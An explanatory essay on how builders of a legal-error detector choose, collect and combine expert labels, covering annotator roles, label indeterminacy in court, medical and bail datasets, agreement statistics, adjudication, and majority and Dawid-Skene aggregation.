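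Coyne compares annotators with authority to a "mini-legislature". They get that authority from being a random or representative sample of the population and from the designers' consent to follow their decisions. They should be asked what the system ought to do, for example whether it should be able to produce a given output. Checking whether they agree makes little sense, because they are setting a standard and need not converge on an existing one. How to combine their votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but some philosophers doubt that it is enough, and a designer might give extra weight to minority groups.

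### The same sentence under each role

The 2025 memo claims that a party may challenge a void judgment "at any time". Suppose a partner at the firm designs the detector and wants it to flag every unqualified statement about a deadline, because clients may act on such statements. Annotators who apply the partner's judgment should label the memo's sentence "error", even if they believe it states the law correctly.

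Specialists in federal procedure, if asked what the law was, would probably have labelled it "no error" in 2025. A survey of professional opinion would instead have produced the share of respondents who chose each label, perhaps 90% for "no error".

Authority is harder to apply, because a random sample of lawyers has no power to change a federal rule. Such a sample could still have authority over what a detector flags if, for example, a bar association built a free detector for its members and promised to follow the vote of a random sample of them. Those members might well vote against flagging the sentence, reasoning that warnings about widely accepted statements waste everyone's time.

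The role also determines what counts as correcting a label. After the Supreme Court's ruling in January 2026, a builder who wanted evidence about the law should change the specialists' label to "error", assuming the rule already had the meaning in 2025 that the Court gave it. The survey remains an accurate record of what lawyers thought in 2025. The partner's label changes only if the partner's policy does, and the bar association's label stands until its members vote again.

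Many project designers mix these roles without noticing. Coyne criticizes designs that recruit people for their independent judgment or standing and then remove those who disagree with the designers. In 2025, a builder who screened specialists against an answer key taken from the leading treatise could have dismissed the one lawyer who read the rule as the Supreme Court later did. Vague instructions cause a related problem. The InstructGPT annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whose standard of harm to use. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotator agreement is often low. Mixing roles can work when the partner simply wants to track the law, in which case annotators who extend the partner's judgment should be experts on the law rather than on the partner.

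Coyne chooses the annotators' role by looking at the standard behind the question. If the standard holds regardless of what anyone believes, annotators should usually provide evidence. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, their labels should not be treated as evidence, and the designers must rely on their own judgment or on someone with authority. In law, this test raises the dispute between Dworkin and Hart, because a builder can observe that lawyers persistently disagree but not that no standard settles the matter.

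Coyne's main practical recommendation, which avoids some of this difficulty, is to split an annotation task into separate questions and choose a role for each. For the memo, a builder could ask whether the cited case exists, whether most appeals courts accept the statement, and whether the wording is cautious enough for the firm. Those questions have answers even if the law is unsettled. The builder then needs a theory of legal truth only to decide whether the statement is correct.

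### How much the wording matters

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people label items differently when they judge facts than when they judge whether a rule was violated. The researchers invented four simple rules, including an office dress code and a policy on school meals, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each. One group of annotators, who did not see the rule, said whether features such as high sugar content were present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if an annotator reported any forbidden feature. Another group saw the rule and said directly whether the item violated it. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

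The questions about features produced more violations than the other method, though logically the two should give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. It remained when the first group was given some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Models trained on the answers to these questions found too many violations, and they lost as much accuracy as if 20–40% label noise had been added.

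Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. Their annotators were online workers applying made-up rules, so the effect might be smaller or larger among lawyers. Still, asking annotators "Does this sentence leave out a time limit?" may not produce the same labels as asking "Is this sentence an error?"

### Rulings and corrections as labels

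A builder can use decisions that institutions have already made as labels instead of hiring annotators. Court rulings, appeals and published corrections are cheap to collect and carry dates, and rulings come from bodies with authority over the question.

A model trained on rulings learns to predict rulings, which can be final and still mistaken, like those of Hart's scorer. A model trained on appeals court decisions up to 2025 might have predicted the next such decision about void judgments very well and still been wrong about the rule. The eventual outcome is the right label for a memo's prediction that a court will probably set aside a judgment, but it is only evidence of whether a sentence about what the law requires is correct.

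Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting court decisions and found that only about 7% actually predict them. Many systems use a summary of the facts that became available only after the outcome was known, and the person who wrote it may have described the facts in a way that suits the result.

Corrections have a different weakness. A statement that nobody has corrected may be right, or nobody may have checked it. The builder has good reason to label a statement "error" only if someone has corrected it, as when a court overrules it or a publisher retracts it.

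### Label indeterminacy

Sometimes the outcome that would supply a label never happened. When two parties settle a lawsuit, for example, no amount of research can establish how the court would have ruled. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) coined the term label indeterminacy for this problem in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*. Every method of estimating the unknowable labels requires an arbitrary choice or an assumption that nobody can verify, so a builder has no principled way to choose among the methods.

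Legal indeterminacy is a separate matter, since it concerns whether the law fixes an answer. Even if Dworkin is right and the settled lawsuit had one correct resolution, we still don't know how the court would have ruled. Conversely, if a court has ruled on a question that the law left open, the builder knows the outcome.

Leaving out all the settled lawsuits would make the sample unrepresentative, because parties don't settle at random. The builder has to choose between that bias and labels that rest on guesswork.

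### Nine ways to label the same court's cases

*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) measured how much this choice matters at the European Court of Human Rights. Most of the cases studied went to a Chamber of seven judges. A few reached the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 whose rulings are final and can depart from a Chamber's. The researchers treated Grand Chamber rulings as the ground truth, which made the label of every other case indeterminate because nobody knows what the Grand Chamber would have decided.

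When the Grand Chamber leaves a Chamber ruling alone, that is only weak evidence that the ruling was acceptable. Krenc (2025), in *The Five-Judge Panel of the Grand Chamber*, explains that a losing party can ask for a referral only in exceptional cases, and that a panel of five judges accepts about 5% of requests. The panel gives no reasons. Its members sometimes disagree with a Chamber's result but still prefer not to refer the case, perhaps because another pending case is better suited to deciding the issue.

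The dataset contained 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about the right to a fair trial. Steging and Zbiegień trained a language model to decide from the facts of a case whether the Court had found a violation. They trained it on cases from before 2015 and tested it on later ones, which left 871 Chamber cases and only 34 Grand Chamber cases for testing. Since the Court had found violations in most training cases, they built seven training sets, each with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. They labelled each set in nine ways, which gave 63 versions of the training data.

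Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares a model's yes-or-no answers with the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "violation" and "no violation" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. The researchers multiplied the result by 100, so 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −100 means every answer is wrong. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because a model that always answered "violation" would have scored about 70% on the Chamber test cases.

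The table gives the average score over the seven training sets, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| How the builder labels the training cases | What this assumes | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Score on 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep each Chamber ruling as it is | The Grand Chamber would have agreed | −4.67 ± 6.10 | 14.43 ± 2.61 |
| Use only Grand Chamber cases | Cases reach the Grand Chamber at random | 18.74 ± 19.96 | 0.14 ± 2.95 |
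| Use only Grand Chamber cases, with more weight on those that resemble Chamber cases | Every case could have reached the Grand Chamber, and the data include everything that affected its chances | 23.11 ± 17.36 | 1.23 ± 6.78 |
| Copy the ruling in the most similar Grand Chamber case | The measure of similarity captures what matters legally | 5.49 ± 10.97 | 9.10 ± 6.60 |
| Enter each Chamber case seven times, once with each judge's vote | All votes are equally valid, even when they conflict | −5.86 ± 14.71 | 16.17 ± 4.35 |
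| Use the share of judges who voted for a violation | An average of the votes is meaningful | 1.89 ± 17.31 | 14.47 ± 3.93 |
| Label "violation" if any judge voted for one | Judges who vote for a violation are right | 1.42 ± 19.20 | 11.58 ± 5.52 |
| Label "no violation" if any judge voted against one | Judges who vote against a violation are right | 3.86 ± 16.55 | 14.37 ± 3.06 |
| Keep only unanimous Chamber cases | Unanimous judges are right | 1.29 ± 13.40 | 15.15 ± 3.71 |

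Keeping the Chamber's labels, the usual practice in this field, produced a model that could reproduce Chamber rulings to some extent but, on this evidence, could not reproduce Grand Chamber rulings. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases showed the opposite pattern. Entering each judge's vote separately scored highest on Chamber cases and lowest on Grand Chamber cases, so a builder who tested only on Chamber cases would have chosen that method.

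The Grand Chamber scores are too uncertain to rank the methods. On 34 cases, a model that guessed at random would typically score about 17 points above or below zero, so even a score of 23 could easily be luck. The results also varied widely from one training set to another. The Chamber scores are more reliable, since chance would typically move them by only about 3 points, but they don't measure correctness if Chamber labels are indeterminate.

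The pattern may have arisen because the two kinds of model learned different legal standards, or because each did better on the type of document it had seen. Grand Chamber cases are much longer on average than Chamber cases, so the researchers had to cut the middle out of many of them. A balanced training set of Grand Chamber cases also contained only 116 examples, compared with 1,376 for Chamber cases.

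The effect on individual cases is clearer. For one Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 under the method that labels a case a violation if even one judge voted for one, and 0.02 under the method that keeps only unanimous cases. The gap between two methods was equally large for another case. Steging and Zbiegień examined both cases and found no clear reason for the gaps.

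### Heart patients and bail

The hospital study by Schoeffer and colleagues had a larger set of known outcomes and more troubling results. They wanted to predict whether patients in a coma after cardiac arrest would recover. Of 2,676 patients, 1,650 had died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would have woken up. For most of these patients, the researchers had estimates from three experts each, drawn from an international panel of 38 that Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had assembled for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*.

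The researchers compared ten models, each trained with a different way of handling the unknown labels. The models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes, correctly ranking two patients with different outcomes about 92–93% of the time. But for 19.6% of the patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. Doctors often use 1% as a threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment. The model that relied on the most optimistic expert placed 0.6% of the patients with unknown outcomes at or below that threshold, while the model that assumed the doctors had been right to withdraw treatment placed 52% there.

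An ordinary test on known cases would therefore not have shown that the choice of labels mattered. The models also disagreed more about patients with unknown outcomes than about the others, so the differences were not just the usual variation between models.

Bail decisions have the same structure. If a judge refuses bail, the defendant almost always appears in court, because they are in jail. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear. They compared five ways of labelling the cases in which detention had affected the outcome, each with three types of model. On cases with known outcomes, all fifteen combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on the same scale as the human rights study, but changing the labelling method shifted the predictions more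 than changing the type of model did.

The choice of label for detained defendants also has legal implications. If the builder keeps the recorded label, "appeared", the model is trained to rate people as reliable even though a judge thought them too risky to release. Relabelling them all as "failed to appear" assumes that every past decision to detain was right, and judges who rely on the model may repeat those decisions. A defendant can't easily challenge either label, because nobody can show what would have happened on release.

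The bail study suggests using these two extremes as bounds to test how sensitive a model is. A builder of the memo detector could do the same by training one version with every statement that no higher court has reviewed labelled "no error", and another with the disputed ones among them labelled "error". If the two versions give different verdicts on a new sentence, the verdict depends on the builder's assumption, and users ought to know that. Schoeffer and colleagues also propose predicting something observable, such as how experts assessed similar cases. For the memo, that could be the share of appeals courts that accepted a statement on a given date.

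### Keeping only unanimous items

Discarding every item on which the experts disagree may not spare a builder all these choices, because unanimous experts can still share a mistake. It does leave labels that look uncontroversial, and a careless slip by one annotator is unlikely to survive.

In the human rights study, training only on unanimous cases brought no clear benefit. The score on Chamber cases was 15.15, compared with 14.43 for training on every ruling, and the score on Grand Chamber cases was close to zero. This training also did not make the model's predictions cautious in disputed cases. The researchers examined two cases individually, both of which had divided the judges, and in each the model trained on unanimous cases gave one of the two most extreme predictions.

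The builder must also decide what counts as agreement, because two definitions that both require unanimous experts can give very different results. When Schoeffer and colleagues kept the patients for whom all three experts' estimates fell on the same side of the 1% threshold, the resulting model placed 10.9% of patients with unknown outcomes at or below that threshold. When they kept only the patients for whom all three experts saw almost no hope, the figure was 43.9%, about four times as high.

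The size of the panel matters too. If each lawyer independently has a 90% chance of approving a sentence, three lawyers will all approve it 73% of the time, but seven only 48% of the time. A sentence can therefore drop out of the training data because the builder hired more lawyers, even though professional opinion about it has not changed.

Unanimous items suit a detector with a modest purpose, such as catching mistakes that any competent lawyer would recognize. "Error" then means "every lawyer on this panel would reject it", and the builder should tell users so. If the detector is also meant to classify disputed sentences, the builder needs some other reason to trust those classifications, because the training data will contain no disputed examples.

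## Collecting expert verdicts and finding out why they differ

A builder who wants the detector to classify disputed sentences has to keep the items on which lawyers disagree and find out why they disagree. Suppose one lawyer labels the memo's sentence about void judgments "error" and another labels it "no error". One of them may have clicked the wrong button or not known which court the memo concerned. They may have understood the word "error" differently, or they may agree about the law but differ over how misleading a sentence must be before they flag it. One may put a rule's text above precedent while the other does the opposite. Or perhaps neither label reflects a settled view, because the profession has none or because a lawyer who had never considered the point had to choose a label.

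Two conflicting labels look the same whatever caused the disagreement, but how the builder should respond depends on the cause. The builder should correct a label that was a slip, but when the experts follow different schools of interpretation, both labels may be worth keeping.

### Measuring agreement

French civil courts often apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. For example, one article forbids judges to interpret clear contract clauses, and a court may write only that it must apply the contract's clear terms. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, two legally trained readers independently checked 1,015 pairs, each a short court passage and an article, for such cases.

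The researchers made the task hard on purpose. OpenAI's o3 model had examined 40,566 candidate pairs, with instructions to answer no if in doubt, and the researchers chose only from the 4,206 it accepted. One reader turned out to be stricter than the other:

| | Lenient reader: yes | Lenient reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reader: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
| Strict reader: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
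| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

They agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6%. Some of that agreement would have occurred even if they had labelled at random, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The strict reader said yes to 508 of the 1,015 pairs (50.0%) and the lenient reader to 681 (67.1%). If their answers had been unrelated, the expected agreement would have been:

both say yes: 0.500 × 0.671 = 0.336

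both say no: 0.500 × 0.329 = 0.164

agreement by chance: 0.336 + 0.164 = 0.500

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the readers achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. To check whether o3 had wrongly rejected genuine examples, the researchers gave the two readers 100 pairs that it had rejected. The strict reader said no to all 100 and the lenient reader to 98. They agreed 98% of the time, but their kappa was 0, because anyone who always said no would have agreed with the lenient reader just as often. A builder should publish the table of counts along with the kappa.

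Physicians who grade AI answers agree about as well as the French readers did. In HealthBench, a large OpenAI test of AI health advice, physicians judged whether a response met a stated criterion, such as whether it sought missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two graders. Since 77% of the cases passed, two graders would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.36.

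HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 as an automatic grader, and GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. It originally scored 0.709 on a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", where 1 is a perfect match. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 graded responses and obtained 0.707.

### Slips

The simplest way to look for slips is to give the same person the same item again later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) points out that researchers who build language datasets routinely report how well annotators agree with each other but rarely, if ever, how well they agree with themselves. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the disagreement came from momentary lapses. They suspect it could be a lot, because pathologists in another study who saw the same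 breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

Experts may change a verdict without having made a mistake. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, had eight law students mark features such as definitions, obligations and exceptions in 200 provisions of EU law. The students later marked 20 of the provisions again, apparently without recognizing them. One student's two sets of "if–then" statements matched only 46% of the time (kappa −0.08), although the student's original labels had agreed well with those of two colleagues (kappas 0.71 and 0.79). The researchers concluded that the student had found more than one answer justified. That is plausible, but fatigue could also explain the pattern, because the second session came at the end of a long project.

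The EU project's researchers also told the students which of their labels were in dispute, but not what their colleagues had chosen, and let them reconsider. Agreement rose in 14 of the 18 categories. For the wording of exceptions, it rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two annotators. The students couldn't copy their colleagues' answers, so much of the gain probably came from correcting mistakes. Agreement about which clauses grant a right fell slightly, which suggests that those disputes had some other cause.

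Written reasons help distinguish mistakes from defensible choices. In VariErr (2024), a dataset by Weber-Genzel, Peng, de Marneffe and Plank, annotators decided whether one English sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. An annotator who later rejects their own explanation has probably made a mistake. If colleagues who chose a different label accept an annotator's explanation, the sentence pair probably supports more than one label.

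In the memo task, suppose one lawyer chose "error" because the rule says "within a reasonable time", and a colleague chose "no error" because eleven appeals courts hold otherwise. The first lawyer could accept the colleague's reason as respectable without changing their own verdict. The procedure takes a lot of work, since the 500 items in VariErr required 7,732 of these judgments. It also depends on annotators being willing to admit mistakes, and it won't expose a mistake they all share.

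### Missing information and unclear questions

Experts who lack the same piece of information may fill the gap with different assumptions. A separate group of physicians had sorted many of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

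This result is surprising, because one would expect physicians to disagree most where medicine has no clear answer. Perhaps they agree that a good response to an open question should say the question is open. But the categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with better information.

Missing context also causes disagreement in law. The EU students saw one provision at a time. One provision let traders keep selling existing stocks that they had labelled before a certain date. Some students marked it as an exception, but they could not check whether there was a general rule that it departed from. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) examined disagreements between legal experts about which facts mattered in human rights cases, and traced them mainly to underspecified legal context.

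To test for this cause, a builder can give the lawyers the missing facts and ask again. If they now agree, the detector will need those facts too. Without them, its training data may contain identical sentences with opposite labels because the sentences came from memos about two different courts.

An unclear question is harder to detect, because people who understand it differently may each answer consistently. Students following the EU guidelines had to mark references to documents that count as law. One student included technical standards and another did not. Asking either of them again would have produced the same answer. Asking for their reasons would have revealed the problem, and one more line in the guidelines would have solved it. In the memo task, two lawyers have answered different questions if one writes "courts reject this" and the other writes "correct, but the client could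 miss a deadline".

Rewriting the question can therefore reduce disagreement and test whether the wording caused it. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, asked law students to identify eight types of argument in Czech court decisions. Agreement was about 0.95 for arguments from case law, which usually come with a citation, but only about 0.2 for arguments from practical consequences. The researchers tried better definitions, merged categories, extra examples and flowcharts, but agreement on the three hardest types improved only modestly. They concluded that the problem was the concepts, which legal theorists use confidently but which fit real decisions badly.

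Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that if experts cannot agree on criteria for applying a label, the legal concept itself may need more work. A builder can then replace the label with narrower questions, as Coyne recommends, or leave it out.

### Different thresholds

Two annotators can weigh the evidence in the same way but need different amounts of it before they say yes. The clearest sign of this is that one says yes more often than the other. In the French study, the lenient reader accepted 173 more pairs than the strict reader, so they were bound to disagree on at least 173, about half of the 339 disputes. If their thresholds had been the only difference, the lenient reader would have accepted everything the strict reader accepted, but the table shows 83 pairs that only the strict reader accepted.

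One dispute involved an article that lets a party to a contract withhold performance if the other side's failure is serious enough. The court wrote that a company had not proved it was permanently without electricity, so it was not justified in withholding its performance entirely. The lenient reader thought the court was applying the seriousness requirement, but the strict reader disagreed. The passage mixes legal reasoning with a finding of fact, and the instructions did not say how much reasoning was enough.

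Differences in experts' thresholds matter more in some tasks than in others. In HealthBench, differences in how generously individual physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Where thresholds do cause a dispute, the builder has to settle it by deciding how cautious the detector should be, because more legal research will not resolve it. The instructions can then give examples on both sides of the chosen threshold.

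### How an adjudicator sets the gold label

Many projects skip this diagnosis and ask another expert to settle each dispute. In the French study, a third legally trained researcher ruled on all 339 disputed pairs and sided with the strict reader in 73.5% of them. This might suggest that the strict reader understood the task better.

The counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the adjudicator rejected most pairs regardless of which reader had accepted them. The adjudicator accepted only 25 of the 339 pairs. Together with the 73.5%, this implies that the adjudicator rejected 240 of the 256 pairs that only the lenient reader had accepted, and 74 of the 83 that only the strict reader had accepted. Nearly all of the adjudicator's agreements with the strict reader were therefore rejections.

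The final labels were therefore stricter than either reader's. They mark 450 pairs (44%) as yes, compared with 50% for the strict reader and 67% for the lenient one. An adjudicator who accepted every disputed pair would have produced 764 yes labels (75%). A detector trained on the published labels would learn one person's threshold for close cases, although the final labels don't show that the threshold is one person's.

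The adjudicator also never reviewed the 425 pairs that both readers had accepted, and someone that strict might have rejected some of them. The gold labels may reflect a stricter standard for disputed pairs than for the rest. A builder could check for this by including some items the readers agreed on, unmarked, among those the adjudicator reviews.

Van Dijck and colleagues had the same problem. One of them acted as arbiter and was supposed to correct only labels that broke the guidelines, so that genuine disagreements would remain. Afterwards, agreement was almost perfect in many categories, including 0.96 for clauses that define a law's scope. The researchers took this as a warning that the arbiter had probably applied a personal reading of the guidelines.

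Koref and colleagues limited the arbiter's power in two ways. For types of argument, the arbiter could choose only a label that one of the original annotators had proposed, so at least two people supported every final label. The researchers also published all the original labels, which lets others see where the arbiter's choice decided the final label.

Such openness is unusual. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) reviewed how the builders of legal datasets handle disagreement and found that they had removed all traces of it from every dataset he analysed. Many of the accompanying papers give little detail on how the builders got from the original labels to the gold standard. According to van Dijck and colleagues, the 29 publications in Braun's review had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76. That is much higher than the French study's, but without the individual labels it is hard to tell whether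 the annotators were better or the questions easier.

### Schools of thought and missing opinions

If annotators still disagree once they have full information, a clear question and a stated threshold, they may belong to different schools of thought. In their written reasons, they will then cite the same materials but rank them differently. A lawyer who puts text above precedent in the void-judgment dispute should tend to do so on other sentences too, so the builder can look for that pattern. An adjudicator is a poor remedy because the adjudicator also belongs to a school. It is better to recruit annotators from each of the main schools and record which school each label comes from.

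Sometimes the reasons show no such pattern, and lawyers on both sides accept that the other answer is defensible. Koref and colleagues found good reasons for either label in most of their annotators' disagreements, and few clear mistakes. The builder can mark such items as open instead of pressing the annotators for a verdict that none of them holds firmly.

An annotator may also have no opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the process that trains language models on people's ratings. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no view, either to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

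- A non-attitude has no preference behind it.
- A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

They propose testing for these by repeating items, rewording them, changing their order and comparing answers to related items. In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7%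 of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depended on the researchers' own judgment of whether an exchange gave people anything to have a preference about. Unlike people rating greetings, a lawyer who has never considered void judgments can read the rule and the cases and form a view, which may be good evidence. The risk of recording a non-attitude is greatest when the form requires an immediate verdict. The French readers could answer "I don't know" or set an item aside for review, and a builder can offer the same options.

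When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the harm ratings of annotators who contradicted themselves, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so removing the others made the labels stricter as well as more stable. The researchers leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

### When experts are simply wrong

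The idea that disagreement carries information goes back largely to two papers. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty rejected the assumption that every item has one true label. According to Borgohain and Mariathas's summary, Aroyo and Welty traced disagreement to ambiguous content, vague guidelines and differences between annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that people still disagreed after the researchers collected more ratings and supplied more context. The French researchers cite both papers to support treating their 339 disputes as a sign of real ambiguity, and found that models' false alarms were also concentrated in those disputes.

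But some disagreements exist because an expert is wrong. One French passage said that a copy of a loan offer was only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that also appears in the Civil Code. The lenient reader concluded that the court was applying the Code. The strict reader objected that the loan was consumer credit, which has its own code and its own rules of proof, and the adjudicator agreed. A lawyer can look up whether a special set of rules governs consumer loans. The adjudicator rejected 61 of the 339 disputed pairs citing a special set of rules, and at least some of those disputes may have been plain mistakes.

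Medical experts make mistakes as well. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as containing 525 conversations with clinicians, with grading criteria written by physicians. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared 985 of the clinical criteria with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of them and contradicted 28, or just under 3%. The comparison used a language model and allowed for an error rate of up to 3%, so some of the 28 may be false alarms. A guideline can also be out of date. Still, a criterion that contradicts current guidance needs checking, even if a senior physician wrote it.

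A builder who treats every minority label as a legitimate perspective will keep the mistaken ones too, but written reasons can show which labels to check. If a lawyer in the minority on void judgments had written "the rule makes no exception for them", the builder could have read the rule to see whether that was true.

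## Combining several verdicts into training labels

Some sentences will still have conflicting verdicts after the lawyers have corrected their slips and the builder has clarified the question. Each needs a training target. The builder can count votes, give more weight to reliable lawyers, record the split, or model each lawyer separately. These methods rest on different assumptions about why the lawyers disagree, so the choice can change what the detector learns, as with the nine ways of labelling the human rights cases.

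### Majority vote and the Condorcet jury theorem

The simplest method is to take the majority verdict. Its best-known defence is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem assumes that the group votes on two options, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters err independently. Under these premises, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

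Suppose five independent lawyers are each right about a sentence 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360

all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

majority right: 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, or about 84%

If all five lawyers instead repeat one reading from the same treatise, they are all right or all wrong. The majority is then right only 70% of the time, the same as a single lawyer.

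Most real panels fall in between. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". They prove a theorem with more defensible premises, under which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. For example, suppose a familiar maxim misleads lawyers about a fifth of the sentences. Each lawyer is right 30% of the time about those sentences and 80% of the time about the rest, which is 70% overall. A panel of five gets 79% of the sentences right. An enormous panel gets 80%, because it is nearly always right about the ordinary sentences and nearly always wrong about the misleading ones.

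Jury theorems also assume that an objectively correct answer exists, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems*. If Hart is right that the law has no answer about the toy car until a court decides, a majority vote by a panel of lawyers can show only which answer most of them prefer.

Builders increasingly use language models as annotators, but these models often make the same mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave several models problems from a mathematics test. On 53% of the problems that more than one model got wrong, those models gave the same wrong answer.

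Models can agree even when there is no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models reached 0.35, about the same as between the French readers on real court passages. A kappa of that size can therefore come from shared biases alone.

Agreement among models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the models make different mistakes. In an experiment in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem and a group of different models chose among them. On the reasoning test with the largest gain, the group's choice was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the first model's most common answer. The paper attributes the gain to errors that are less correlated across models.

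### The Dawid-Skene model

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that majority voting is the best possible rule if the annotators are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. If some annotators are more accurate, their votes should count for more. The differences in accuracy can be large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found accuracy between 57.7% and 90.5%.

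Suppose one lawyer, who is right 90% of the time, labels a sentence "error". Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, label it "no error". Before seeing the verdicts, the builder thinks either label equally likely. The probability of these three verdicts, together with each possible truth, is:

the sentence is an error: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

the sentence is not an error: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

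probability of "error" given the verdicts: 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.80

Suppose one lawyer, who is right 90% of the time, says a sentence is an error, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say it isn't. The majority says "no error", but the probability that the sentence is an error is 80%, assuming the lawyers make mistakes independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The same calculation can be done as a weighted vote, in which a lawyer who is right with probability x gets a weight of log(x / (1 − x)). The first lawyer's weight is 2.20 and the others' weights are 0.41 each, so it would take six lawyers with the lower weight to outvote the first.

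The builder rarely knows how accurate each lawyer is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this without knowing any of the right answers. Their motivating case was patient records, where the true response to a question may be unavailable.

Their model gives every item a hidden true label. It gives every annotator a separate error rate for each true label, so one lawyer might miss 30% of real errors but wrongly flag only 5% of correct sentences. It also assumes that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's mistakes tell you nothing about another's. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives formulas for the two steps that the method alternates between:

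1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability of each true label for every item, as in the example above.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate the error rates again, along with how common each label is. A sentence that is 80% likely to be an error counts as eight-tenths of an error and two-tenths of a correct sentence.

The process starts from an initial estimate, such as the share of votes for each label. A lawyer who often agrees with the probable labels gains influence over them, and the updated labels then change the estimates of everyone's reliability. The process stops when the estimates settle.

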